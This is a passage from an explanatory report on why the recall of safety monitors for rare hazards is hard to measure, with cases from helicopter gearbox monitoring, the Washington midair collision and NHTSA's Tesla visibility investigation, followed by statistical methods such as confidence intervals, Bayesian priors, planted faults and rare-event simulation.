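An anomaly score measures how rare a flight is, and a flight can be rare because the crew nearly lost control, because air traffic control sent it on an odd route, or because a sensor broke. Most of the flights that Oehling and Barry's learned search flagged were not real safety events.

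Active learning tries to teach the software this difference without asking experts to label thousands of flights. Pilots first label a small number of flights as significant or harmless. A second model learns from these labels and estimates the probability that a pilot would call each remaining flight significant. The software then selects flights with a probability near 50%, because their labels are likely to change the model more than labels for flights at 2% or 98%. The pilots label these flights, the model trains again, and the cycle repeats until the pilots run out of time or the ranking stops changing.

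This should raise precision, since harmless anomalies will rank lower on the list. It is less clear that it raises recall. If no pilot has ever labelled a certain kind of hazard, the model may classify such flights as harmless with high confidence and never select them for a pilot to label.

Active learning also requires an expert who can label a record correctly by looking at it. A pilot can usually do this for a recorded approach, but a vibration engineer often cannot judge a gearbox's condition until somebody takes it apart.

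### The British trial on helicopter gearboxes

Helicopters are a hard test for anomaly detection because gearbox failures are rare and one failure can bring the aircraft down. North Sea operators have fitted their helicopters with health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS) since the early 1990s. Sensors on the gearbox measure vibration, and software reduces the signal to condition indicators, such as the vibration's strength at the frequency at which two gears' teeth meet. The system traditionally raises an alert when an indicator crosses its threshold.

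In 2002, vibration monitoring gave no alert for a large crack in the bevel pinion, a gear in a Super Puma's main gearbox, although several vibration indicators had been drifting. Mechanics found the crack after they removed the gearbox because of a warning from a chip detector, a magnet that collects metal debris. According to the CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012), such a crack would not normally shed any metal, and the detector gave a warning only because a secondary crack happened to release a fragment.

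The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) therefore commissioned GE Aviation to build a learned detector with Bristow Helicopters, which flew 15 helicopters of the AS332L type at the start of the project. The team's main model for each gear took eight indicators. One version used their absolute values, and another subtracted the running median to pick out trends. The software then fitted a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a sum of overlapping bell-shaped clusters:

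p(x) = Σ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here x is a set of indicator values, and each cluster k has a weight πₖ, a centre μₖ and a spread Σₖ. A low p(x) means the values fit the fleet's history poorly.

The historical data contained unknown faults, which a model trained on it could learn to treat as normal. So the team deliberately fitted too many clusters, then removed those that generalised worst across gearboxes. An engineer set the share of data to discount in this way. It would usually be 1% or 2%, but the team chose 8% because faulty sensors had corrupted so many records. In the first version, an alert required three of the last four scores to be beyond the threshold.

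When the team ran the old data from the cracked pinion through the detector, the trend model's score was clearly abnormal about 40 hours before the gearbox came off, which would have been a valuable warning. But this was a single failure, and it had prompted the project, so the developers knew what they were trying to find.

Bristow then used the detector in service for two periods, in 2006 and 2008. The table compares its alerts with the unfiltered alerts of the existing system.

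| | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Flying hours | 9,951 | 11,096 |
| Alerts from the existing system | 1,381 | 1,749 |
| Alerts from the learned detector | 1,484 | 1,509 |
| Alerts from the learned detector with a stricter threshold | not calculated | 587 |

With the stricter threshold, the learned detector raised 61% fewer alerts and still flagged 14 of the 15 example cases from the second report, although somebody had already noticed all of these cases.

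In the first trial report, the learned detector identified six faults that the existing system had not. Five were in the monitoring equipment, such as sensors and wiring, and one was a possible gearbox fault. The detector missed a problem that the existing system caught, where inspectors found damage to three bearings in a tail rotor. In response, the team added models that used only the shaft indicators, and these clearly flagged the old data.

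Some alerts remained unexplained. On one gearbox, the vibration from a bevel wheel was far too weak, then rose to the fleet's normal level over about a month. On another, an indicator jumped after an engine change and dropped back when mechanics next removed the engine. The detector correctly flagged these readings as unusual, but nobody could say whether they indicated danger.

The possible gearbox fault shows how hard it is to settle such questions. The learned detector had alerted consistently since late 2005, and Bristow removed the gearbox in March 2006 after finding metal contamination. Bristow asked the manufacturer, Eurocopter, for a strip report, which describes what engineers find when they dismantle a component, but received no answer. It did not obtain a strip report for any of the components it rejected over abnormal vibration or metal debris during the two trials, so the team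 had to judge alerts by whether the operator decided maintenance was necessary and whether the readings then returned to normal.

The CAA concluded that the project had "clearly demonstrated" the detector to be effective and practical. The trials support the claim that it is practical, but the evidence that it is effective is weaker, at least for cracked gears. That evidence is mainly one pinion examined afterwards and a set of alerts that nobody could check against the actual gears. A CAA follow-up study on tail rotors had a similar problem, with data from only three failures.

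### What the monitoring showed before two gearbox failures

On 1 April 2009, a few months after the second trial ended, the main gearbox of a Super Puma helicopter, G-REDL, broke up over the North Sea, killing all 16 people on board. The helicopter was an AS332 L2, a later model than those in the trial. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found that a second-stage planet gear, one of several small gears that circle a central one, had fractured from fatigue.

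The Flight Safety Foundation recounts that on 25 March, maintenance staff noticed a HUMS alert about a chip detection in the part of the gearbox that holds the planet gears. They found a metal particle on the detector. The helicopter flew another 36 hours before the accident, and the AAIB (2011) described the particle as the only indication that the gear was about to fail. An earlier AAIB bulletin (2009) noted that the monitoring system logged chip detections without alerting the flight crew.

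AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report 2/2011* (2011) lists two relevant contributory factors. The actions taken after the discovery of a particle did not lead anyone to recognise it as a sign of damage to the planet gear, and the existing detection methods gave no further indication of the damage. So a detector caught the hazard, but the response to its alert failed, and vibration monitoring gave no later warning.

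On 29 April 2016 another second-stage planet gear fractured, this time in an Airbus Helicopters EC225 registered LN-OJF, near Turøy in Norway. The main rotor came off, and all 13 people on board died. None of the helicopter's monitoring systems had given a warning. The Accident Investigation Board Norway (2018) found that the cracks had grown beneath the surface of the gear until it failed. It recommended that EASA set performance requirements for chip detection, which the certification rules for large helicopters lacked. It also said that it might be impossible to design an effective enough warning system for such failures.

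The cracked pinion had changed several recorded vibration indicators, so machine learning could produce a better decision rule that uses them. If a crack in a planet gear neither sheds metal nor changes the vibration that the sensors pick up, no rule fitted to those measurements will find it. Better sensors or a gear design that tolerates cracks might help, but a lower alarm threshold would mostly produce more false alarms.

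### Close encounters before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided at night near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Earlier records did contain signs of the danger. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined them, and the table gives some of the counts from its report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). All are for encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport.

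| Record | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
| Within 500 feet, on two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |
| Collision-avoidance commands to airline crews | 2021 to 2024 | 78 |
| Voluntary pilot reports of close calls | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
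| Mandatory controller reports of close calls | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |

The first two rows come from 944,179 commercial arrivals and departures. About one in 60 came within the wider limits, and about one in 11,000 within the narrower ones. The counts are hard to compare because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control, had no standard definition of a close encounter. Price (2026), who led the safety data group at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the FAA programme's first estimates conflicted with later ones.

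The FAA already had an automated system for ranking encounters, Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA). It scans radar data for aircraft less than 8.33 nautical miles apart and calculates a risk index from their current distance, their projected closest distance and how fast they are closing. If the index passes a threshold, ARIA sends a report to human reviewers. It produced 874 reports for the area around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, a period that includes the collision. The reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The NTSB criticised the reviews as subjective and largely concerned with whether anyone had broken a rule. The FAA also did not routinely combine data on ARIA's encounters to look for dangerous places.

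An outlier search might not have helped, because much of the dangerous behaviour was normal near Reagan National. Of 523 helicopter flights through the stretch of route where the collision happened, 260 exceeded the altitude limit at least once. A model trained on local traffic could easily have learned to treat this as normal. Comparing airports could also have misled analysts. Aircraft near Reagan National received 13.9 collision-avoidance commands per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th out of 257. However, the equipment suppresses these commands below 900 feet during descent to prevent false alarms, and the collision happened at about 278 feet. A written limit on separation would have been more useful here than a measure of rarity, provided that someone acted on the number of violations.

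After a near miss in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did not adopt the idea. The NTSB has since recommended an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database for monitoring such encounters.

### What the FAA has adopted since

In March 2025, the FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, told a congressional hearing that the agency receives "tens of millions of pieces" of safety data, FlightGlobal reported. The agency had begun using machine learning and language models to search incident reports and other sources for areas of concern, and was examining ten hot spots. The FAA's *Rotorcraft Safety Roundtable Media Readout* (2025) describes the same work at airports with charted helicopter routes and in offshore operations.

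Las Vegas was an early focus. Controllers there took closer control of helicopters and gave pilots more warnings about traffic. Rocheleau said collision-avoidance reports fell by 30% in three weeks, according to CNN. If the fall lasts, it is evidence that the new procedures work, but it does not measure the search's recall.

The FAA also used an AI model to summarise reports for the Washington investigation. The model identified several relevant themes, including evasive manoeuvres on approaches to the runway where the jet was about to land. But the investigators had already asked about close calls between helicopters and airplanes near one airport, and identifying that airport before the collision would have been much harder.

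Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds* quotes the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, warning that the FAA must make sure its use of AI "doesn't discount some reports". She did not link AI to the accident. Controllers filed 172,518 mandatory reports related to the Washington airspace over 11 years, and only about one in 1,900 described a close call between a helicopter and an airplane. Her concern is reasonable because a model could summarise the main themes of those reports quite accurately and still omit these close calls.

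## Why recall on rare hazards is hard to measure

An analyst could count the close calls that a summary of the Washington reports left out by reading all 172,518 reports. Most monitors have no comparable record to check against. Nobody has a complete list of the times when glare blinded a car's camera or a gear began to crack, so the total number of hazards, which is the denominator of recall, is unknown. Even where a list exists, people can disagree about which entries the monitor caught.

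### What counts as a miss

Researchers mostly test camera monitors image by image, but a hazard is an event that lasts for seconds. In an invented example, four cars drive through fog at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and each hits a stopped vehicle. Each car's camera takes ten images a second, so it records 100 images in the ten seconds before impact, and the monitor should have flagged them all. Once an alarm starts, it stays on.

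| Car | First alarm before impact | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 seconds | 90 of 100 |
| B | 2.5 seconds | 25 of 100 |
| C | 1 second | 10 of 100 |
| D | none | 0 of 100 |

The monitor flagged 125 of the 400 images, a recall of 31%. If any alarm before the impact counts, it caught three events out of four, or 75%. But an alarm is only useful if it leaves time to stop. A car with speed v, whose driver reacts after a time t and then brakes with deceleration a, needs a stopping distance of

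vt + v²/(2a)

With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 45 + 64 = 109 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 3.6 seconds at its initial speed. Only the driver of car A had that long, so recall drops to 25%. If the alarm applied the brakes directly, there would be no reaction time and the deadline would move to 2.1 seconds before impact. Recall would then be 50%, although the monitor is the same in all four calculations.

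Measuring recall requires a time window that starts when the hazard begins and ends at the last moment when the fallback can still prevent harm. People tend to forget the start time, but without it a monitor that raises an alarm every few minutes gets credit for hazards it never detected.

Measuring recall also requires deciding which conditions count as hazards. Fog on an empty road counts under the usual definition because it can lead to harm, but a test team might count only fog with a stopped vehicle ahead, or only crashes. The choice can greatly change the number of events. Near Reagan National Airport, the NTSB counted 15,214 close encounters under its wider limits and 85 under its narrower ones. A broad definition supplies enough events to measure recall with some precision, but recall on encounters within the wider limits may be a poor guide to recall on the closest ones, which matter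 more.

### Weighting misses by danger

One way to keep the broad definition without treating every miss as equal is to give each object a weight. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, did this for the networks that detect objects around a car. Their safety-weighted recall is, in simplified form,

(sum of the weights of detected objects) / (sum of the weights of all real objects)

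To find an object's weight, the software subtracts the car's velocity from the object's, which lets it treat the car as stationary. It extends the object's path in a straight line and finds the point on that line closest to the car. It then scores the object's current distance from the car, its distance at the closest point, and the time it will take to get there. Each score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most dangerous, and the weight combines all three.

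Suppose a detector finds nine cars that are driving away, each with a weight of 0.1, and misses one on a collision course with a weight of 0.9. Its ordinary recall is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Its safety-weighted recall is 0.9 / 1.8, or 50%.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. In several settings, the detectors that ranked highest on the standard measure were not the best when the results were weighted by danger. This is a good reason to distrust unweighted figures, and the same weights would work for a monitor's misses.

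The weights still depend on somebody's judgement. Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, explain that each score falls to zero beyond a limit chosen in advance, and give 30 metres as an example for distance. With that limit, a stationary object 40 metres ahead scores zero for distance, although a car at motorway speed would reach it in 1.3 seconds. The object could still score on the other two counts. Rønnestad and colleagues also compared the weights with a measure that runs the car's route planner twice, on the real objects and on the detected ones, and checks how far the two plans diverge. Both measures indicated how safe a detector was, but in different ways, and they recommend using the two together.

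Weighting also does not add examples of rare hazards to the data. The nuScenes collection has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, or about five and a half hours of driving. If a few objects have most of the weight, the result depends mostly on whether the detector found those few, even if it also found thousands of harmless cars.

### Tesla's warnings about poor visibility

The timing of alarms is central to a current investigation in the United States. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies entirely on cameras to drive the car while the driver supervises. Tesla added a "degradation detection system" that is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver. This system is a runtime monitor with the driver as the fallback.

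The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating this system in October 2024 after four crash reports, and moved to a more detailed stage, numbered EA26002, in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

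NHTSA evidently does not count a monitor as successful just because it raised an alarm before impact, as it did in some of these crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, defines the alleged defect as a failure to detect the degraded state "and to warn the driver appropriately". It asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, how long after recognition the alert comes, and how long after the alert FSD disengages. For each crash, it also asks how long before impact the last visibility alert came. These are the right questions because together they show how much time each stage took.

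A count also depends on many other choices, as the letter shows. A crash qualifies if FSD was on at any point from 15 seconds before the crash began until it ended. Poor visibility qualifies only if the car cannot clear it, which may exclude ordinary rain and darkness because cars have wipers and headlights. Drivers can also miss an alert that comes on time. According to the letter, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants to know why.

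The nine crashes show that the system misses some hazards, but its recall can't be calculated from them because the investigation only collects cases in which things went wrong. If the system had warned a thousand other drivers in time and they had taken over, none of those cases would be on the list.

The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes with FSD uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting over parts of the period. In a separate audit, NHTSA (2025) examined possible delays in Tesla's crash reports. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection that it says it has fixed. The current investigation will also look at six more recent incidents that may be related.

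Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It would not necessarily have prevented those three, and even if it had, six crashes would remain.

Tesla seems to have fitted at least parts of the system to data, though NHTSA does not call it learned. In its letter, NHTSA asks for the sizes of the training datasets behind two updates, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asks for each update's counts of true and false positives and negatives, which would allow recall to be calculated on a test set. Outsiders are unlikely to see these counts. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality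 for the whole of an earlier answer, so no public version exists. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September for several of the new answers, including the one on individual crashes. The agency had announced no outcome by early December 2026.

### Too few hazards

Suppose a team has settled these definitions, and its monitor catches eight of ten known hazards. The monitor's estimated recall is 80%, but a monitor whose true recall is rather different could easily have produced the same result.

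A standard way to express this is a 95% confidence interval. For a monitor that caught eight out of ten hazards, the interval runs from about 44% to 97%, so the monitor might miss more than half of all hazards or almost none. If its recall were at the lower end, it would catch eight or more out of ten only 2.5% of the time, and if its recall were at the upper end, it would catch eight or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

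| Hazards caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of hazards narrows the confidence interval by a factor of about three. Some earlier results rest on very few hazards. The monitor that Salvi and colleagues built caught none of about a dozen dangerous misses, which rules out a good monitor but is still compatible with a recall of up to about 22% at 95% confidence. The British gearbox detector flagged the only cracked pinion its developers could test it on, which is compatible with any recall above 5% at the same confidence level.

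Safety engineers usually want to show that the miss rate is below some limit. The cheapest possible demonstration is a test with no misses at all. If the true miss rate is m and the hazards are independent of one another, the chance that the monitor catches all n of them is

(1 − m)ⁿ

To show with 95% confidence that m is below 1%, the test must be long enough that a monitor with a miss rate of exactly 1% would pass it no more than 5% of the time:

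0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 1% of hazards, a team needs to test it on 299 hazards without a miss. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after n hazards without a miss is about 3/n. A limit of 10% requires 29 hazards, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. If the test allows one miss, the 1% limit requires 473 hazards.

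These numbers are the minimum, and a monitor that meets the requirement may well fail the test. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the allowed rate, would detect all 299 hazards only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to miss no more than about one hazard in 2,800.

If a hazard occurs once per million kilometres, a vehicle has to drive about 299 million kilometres to encounter 299 of them. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100,000 kilometres a year, would take about 30 years to cover that distance.

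### The misses that nobody reviews

So far the team has known about every hazard in its test, but an airline that searches its own records doesn't know about every hazard they contain. In the running example, reviewers confirmed 80 of the detector's alarms as hazards, and another 20 hazards remain undiscovered among the 999,000 unflagged flights.

Let the airline draw 10,000 of the unflagged flights at random and have pilots review them. If each review takes five minutes, this is 833 hours of work. Suppose they find no hazard. By the rule of three, the share of unflagged flights with a hazard could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which comes to about 300 flights out of 999,000. The lowest recall compatible with the sample is then

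80 / (80 + 300) ≈ 21%

The detector's true recall is 80%, but after 833 hours the airline still can't distinguish it from a detector that catches only 20% of hazards.

With 20 misses among the 999,000 unflagged flights, a random sample of 10,000 will contain none of them about 82% of the time. If the pilots did find one, that would suggest about 100 misses among all the unflagged flights, five times the actual number, and the airline would underestimate recall at 44%.

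The calculation also assumes that pilots recognise every hazard in the flights they review. If they recognise only half, 300 becomes 600 and the lowest compatible recall falls to about 12%.

Hazards already on file can't be used to measure a detector's recall if they were found through its own alarms. The calculation would give 80 out of 80, a recall of 100%, however many hazards the detector had missed. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors perform the definitive examination mainly on patients whose screening test was positive, so most of the test's misses are never found.

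Adding hazards from other sources, such as crew reports, helps only partly. Crews report events that strike them, such as violent manoeuvres, and these are often easy for software to find too. If crews had reported the ten most dramatic of the 100 hazards in the example, the detector might have flagged all ten, and the airline would again have concluded that the detector's recall was 100%.

Even when a detector catches many real events, they give no information about the ones it misses. At the airline that Oehling and Barry studied, the written rules missed some events, and finding them required a second method with different blind spots.

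### Clusters, changing conditions and updates

The figure of 299 is valid only if the hazards are independent, and real hazards rarely are. For example, when fog covers a stretch of motorway for a morning, every car that passes meets much the same fog. If a monitor handles the first car's images correctly, it will probably handle the next car's too, so the second success adds little evidence.

A common approximation for the loss is

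effective number = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of hazards in each cluster, and ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose a monitor catches all 300 hazards in a test, but the hazards come from 30 foggy mornings, ten from each, and ρ is 0.5. The effective number of hazards is 300 / 5.5, or about 55. The team can then claim a miss rate below roughly 5%, whereas 300 independent hazards would have supported a claim of below 1%.

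The same caution applies to test sets of images. Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on 2,212 images, but these showed only 79 runways. For estimating how the monitors would perform at a new airport, the effective sample size is closer to 79 than to 2,212.

Recall also depends on the mix of hazards. If a share wⱼ of hazards is of type j, and the monitor catches a share Rⱼ of that type, then

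overall recall = Σ wⱼRⱼ

A monitor's overall recall depends on the mix of hazards it encounters. For example, a monitor that catches 95% of dangerous glare and 40% of dangerous dust would have an overall recall of 89.5% in a region where 90% of hazards are glare and 10% are dust. In a desert region where the two are equally common, the same monitor's recall would be 67.5%, even if the developers had measured the first figure correctly. A change of season or route can also alter the mix and so change the recall.

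Software updates also limit how much evidence can accumulate. An update can improve the monitor or break something that used to work, so strictly speaking, evidence from the old version is about a different system. If a fleet meets ten hazards between monthly updates and the monitor catches them all, the evidence for that version alone shows only that its miss rate is below 26%, at 95% confidence. After two years at this rate, there will be 240 successes spread over 24 versions. How many of them count as evidence for the latest version depends on how much each update changed the monitor.

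This is a practical problem in the Tesla case. When NHTSA closed the first stage of its investigation, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the updated detection system or which vehicles had it. It also noted Tesla's public statement that a "direct photon-counting" technique eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If so, crashes from 2023 are little guide to how well today's cars cope with glare, and measuring that would take new data. Changes meant to reduce false braking can also lower recall, for example by raising a threshold. NHTSA asked Tesla which changes it had made since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they had altered the rate of false negatives.

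### How far mileage can go

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the general case against demonstrating safety by running a system and waiting for failures in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Designers of the most critical aircraft systems aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one computer, or 34 years for 10,000 computers running at once.

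Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. The first is to track how the failure rate falls as engineers fix faults, then extrapolate the trend, but at such low rates the extrapolation needs an enormous amount of testing. The second is to have separate teams write versions of a program and multiply the versions' failure probabilities, which is valid only if the versions fail independently. In experiments, separately written programs had failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and proving independence at these rates would require the testing that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

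A miss rate of 1% is a modest target next to one in a billion, but testing a monitor against it saves almost no driving if engineers wait for hazards to occur on the road. If one hazard occurs per million kilometres, a monitor that misses 1% of them misses one per 100 million kilometres. Demonstrating that rate directly, without looking at the monitor, takes about 300 million kilometres without a missed hazard, practically the same distance as before. Testing the monitor separately helps only if engineers can get hazards faster than they occur on the road, for example by staging or simulating them.

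*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, makes the corresponding calculation for whole vehicles. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by driving alone before selling the cars, and would need other methods.

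Fleets are now far larger than a hundred cars, and for a manufacturer of Tesla's size, mileage is no longer the main constraint. NHTSA's letter quotes a post in which Tesla says that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 330 million kilometres a day. At one hazard per million kilometres, such a fleet would meet 299 hazards in about 22 hours. Not all of this driving is with FSD on, and the hazards would hardly be independent, but even a small fraction of it would far exceed any test programme that Kalra and Paddock had in mind.

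The mileage does not establish the further claim in Tesla's post that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". It guarantees that the cars will meet rare hazards, but to calculate recall, someone still has to find those hazards in the recordings, including the ones that ended harmlessly, and check whether the monitor raised an alarm in time. Crashes are among the easiest of these events to find, and Tesla says it could not identify even those uniformly.

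### What earlier evidence can replace

All the calculations above assume that the team knows nothing about the monitor beyond the test results. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, 1993) examines what happens when the team knows more.

In Bayesian reasoning, a person starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. Someone who starts with no idea of a system's failure rate, and then watches it run for a time t without a failure, should give it only about an even chance of running for another t without one. Similarly, if every miss rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely for a monitor beforehand, then after it catches 299 hazards without a miss, the chance that it will catch the next 299 is 300/599, or just over half.

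Someone can be confident about a period much longer than the test only if they had good reasons for confidence before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini considered several such reasons, including sound development practice, experience with similar systems and knowledge of how the components fit together. Each can support a somewhat stronger claim, and a combination can support more than any one alone. But Littlewood and Strigini found no combination that came close to justifying a claim of one failure in a billion hours for complex software.

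But few people require anything so extreme of a monitor, and at more moderate levels prior knowledge can save a good deal of testing. Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues argued this for automated vehicles in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). They pointed out that the usual mileage calculations ignore everything a developer knows before the first road test, and proposed a method that uses this knowledge and makes pessimistic assumptions where it is missing.

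An invented example in the same spirit shows the size of the effect. Suppose that design reviews, laboratory tests and experience with an earlier version justify 90% confidence that a monitor's miss rate is at most 0.1%. Nothing is known about the remaining 10%, so the team assumes the worst: if the miss rate is not that low, it is just above the 1% limit, where it is hardest to detect. After n hazards without a miss, the probability that the monitor breaks the limit is

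0.1 × 0.99ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.999ⁿ)

This falls below 5% after 83 hazards, 216 fewer than the 299. At one hazard per million kilometres, that saves the team about 216 million kilometres of driving, more than two thirds of the total.

The number of hazards needed depends heavily on the team's initial confidence. If that confidence is 50%, the team needs 326 hazards, so the prior evidence has not reduced the number. If it is 95%, the team needs none, and the case depends entirely on how it arrived at 95%. For a check on an aircraft's bank angle, engineers can gain much of that confidence by verifying the code against a written limit. They cannot do this for a monitor that judges images, because nobody can specify exactly which patterns of pixels show dangerous fog. Most of the confidence would have to come from testing the monitor on hazards that people had deliberately found or created.

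## Ways to estimate recall when real hazards are scarce

Engineers can plant hazards, simulate them, estimate their number from milder events, or search flight records for them more efficiently than by random sampling. These methods can greatly reduce the driving and reviewing required, but each relies on an assumption that the team usually cannot check with the same data.

### Planted faults

The most direct method is to add known faults, such as dirt on the lens or a frozen speed reading, to some recordings of ordinary drives and then run the monitor on them. Its recall on those faults is the number it flags in time divided by the number planted. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by planting targets. The team knows where every fault is, so nobody has to search for misses, and software can plant 299 faults in minutes.

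Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a monitor on 100 scenarios that they constructed in NuPlan, a benchmark for automated driving. The scenarios contain perception failures, such as a vehicle that the car's sensors miss. The monitor is meant to ignore failures that do not affect the car's planned path. When it detects a fault, it builds an alternative version of the scene, for instance with a vehicle that the radar detected and the camera missed. It then estimates

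Pr(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

Here A is the danger of the planned path in the scene the car perceived, B is its danger in the alternative scene, and θ is the acceptable limit. A high probability means the plan may look safe only because of the fault, so the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was twice that of the best existing method.

This is good evidence about the kinds of fault that were constructed. But the design assumes that software can identify the fault from a finite list, and that the alternative scenes include the true one. Antonante and colleagues argue that the true scene will be included if at least one part of the perception system got the answer right. If neither the radar nor the camera detects a stopped lorry, the monitor has no data from which to build a scene that includes it. A test without such cases will not reveal this weakness,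 however many faults it contains.

Suppose the kinds of hazard planted in the test make up 60% of the hazards a fleet will meet, and the monitor catches 95% of those. Its overall recall would be 97% if it caught all the other hazards and 57% if it caught none. The test cannot narrow this range because it includes none of the other 40%. The team would also have to guess the 60% figure.

Planted faults can also differ from the real faults they imitate. A pasted patch of dirt may have a sharp edge that real dirt lacks, and a learned monitor could respond to the edge. Recall varies with the type of fault. The OOD monitor for runway images caught most of the network's errors in fog but few in frosted blur. A poor result is easier to interpret than a good one, because a monitor that misses a third of the crude faults its own developers planted is unlikely to do well on subtler ones.

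### Rare-event simulation

A simulator can produce whole sequences of events, including the combinations of small errors that lead to a crash. But if a crash occurs in one simulated run out of 10,000, most runs are wasted. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting produce failures more often, then correct the estimate for the higher failure rate.

In an invented example, a car hits an obstacle only if its detector misses the obstacle in two consecutive checks. Each check misses with a probability of 1%, independently of the other, so the car crashes in one run out of 10,000. A thousand ordinary runs would probably contain no crash. With importance sampling, the team raises the probability of a miss to 50%, and about 250 of the 1,000 runs end in a crash. It then gives each crash a weight of (0.01 / 0.5)², or 0.0004, to correct for the change. The estimate is 250 × 0.0004 / 1,000 = 0.0001,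 which is the right answer. In general, for N runs,

estimated probability = (1/N) Σ p(x)/q(x)

The sum covers the runs x that end in failure. The probability of run x is p(x) under real conditions and q(x) under the altered ones.

The technique works well when the team knows what causes failures. A poor choice of altered conditions can make most weights tiny and a few enormous, so the estimate depends on a handful of runs or misses the important ones.

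Multilevel splitting leaves the conditions alone and approaches the failure in stages. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, used it as follows:

1. Simulate 250 runs and score each by how close it came to breaking a traffic rule.
2. Discard the 25 safest runs and use their scores to set a new danger level.
3. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, up to the moment when the survivor passed the new level. Simulate the rest of the copy again with fresh random errors.
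4. Repeat until the danger level reaches an actual violation.

Each stage keeps 90% of the runs, so the estimated probability after M stages is 0.9^M times the share of final runs that break the rule. Estimating the probability of a one-in-10,000 event takes about 87 stages, or roughly 2,400 full and partial runs. Ordinary simulation would need a million runs to produce about 100 such events.

The simulated car was on a motorway and had to change lanes around a stationary obstacle while two other vehicles merged. Each run lasted four seconds. Only the car's perception varied randomly between runs. A statistical model, fitted to 65,500 records from a real laser-based detector, determined when the car missed a vehicle and how far it misjudged the positions of the vehicles it detected. The researchers ran 100,000 ordinary simulations as a reference for comparing several methods. The table gives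 the estimated number of violations per 100,000 runs, averaged over five repetitions for every method except the reference.

| Traffic rule | Reference | 250 ordinary runs | Importance sampling, fixed conditions | Importance sampling, learned conditions | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
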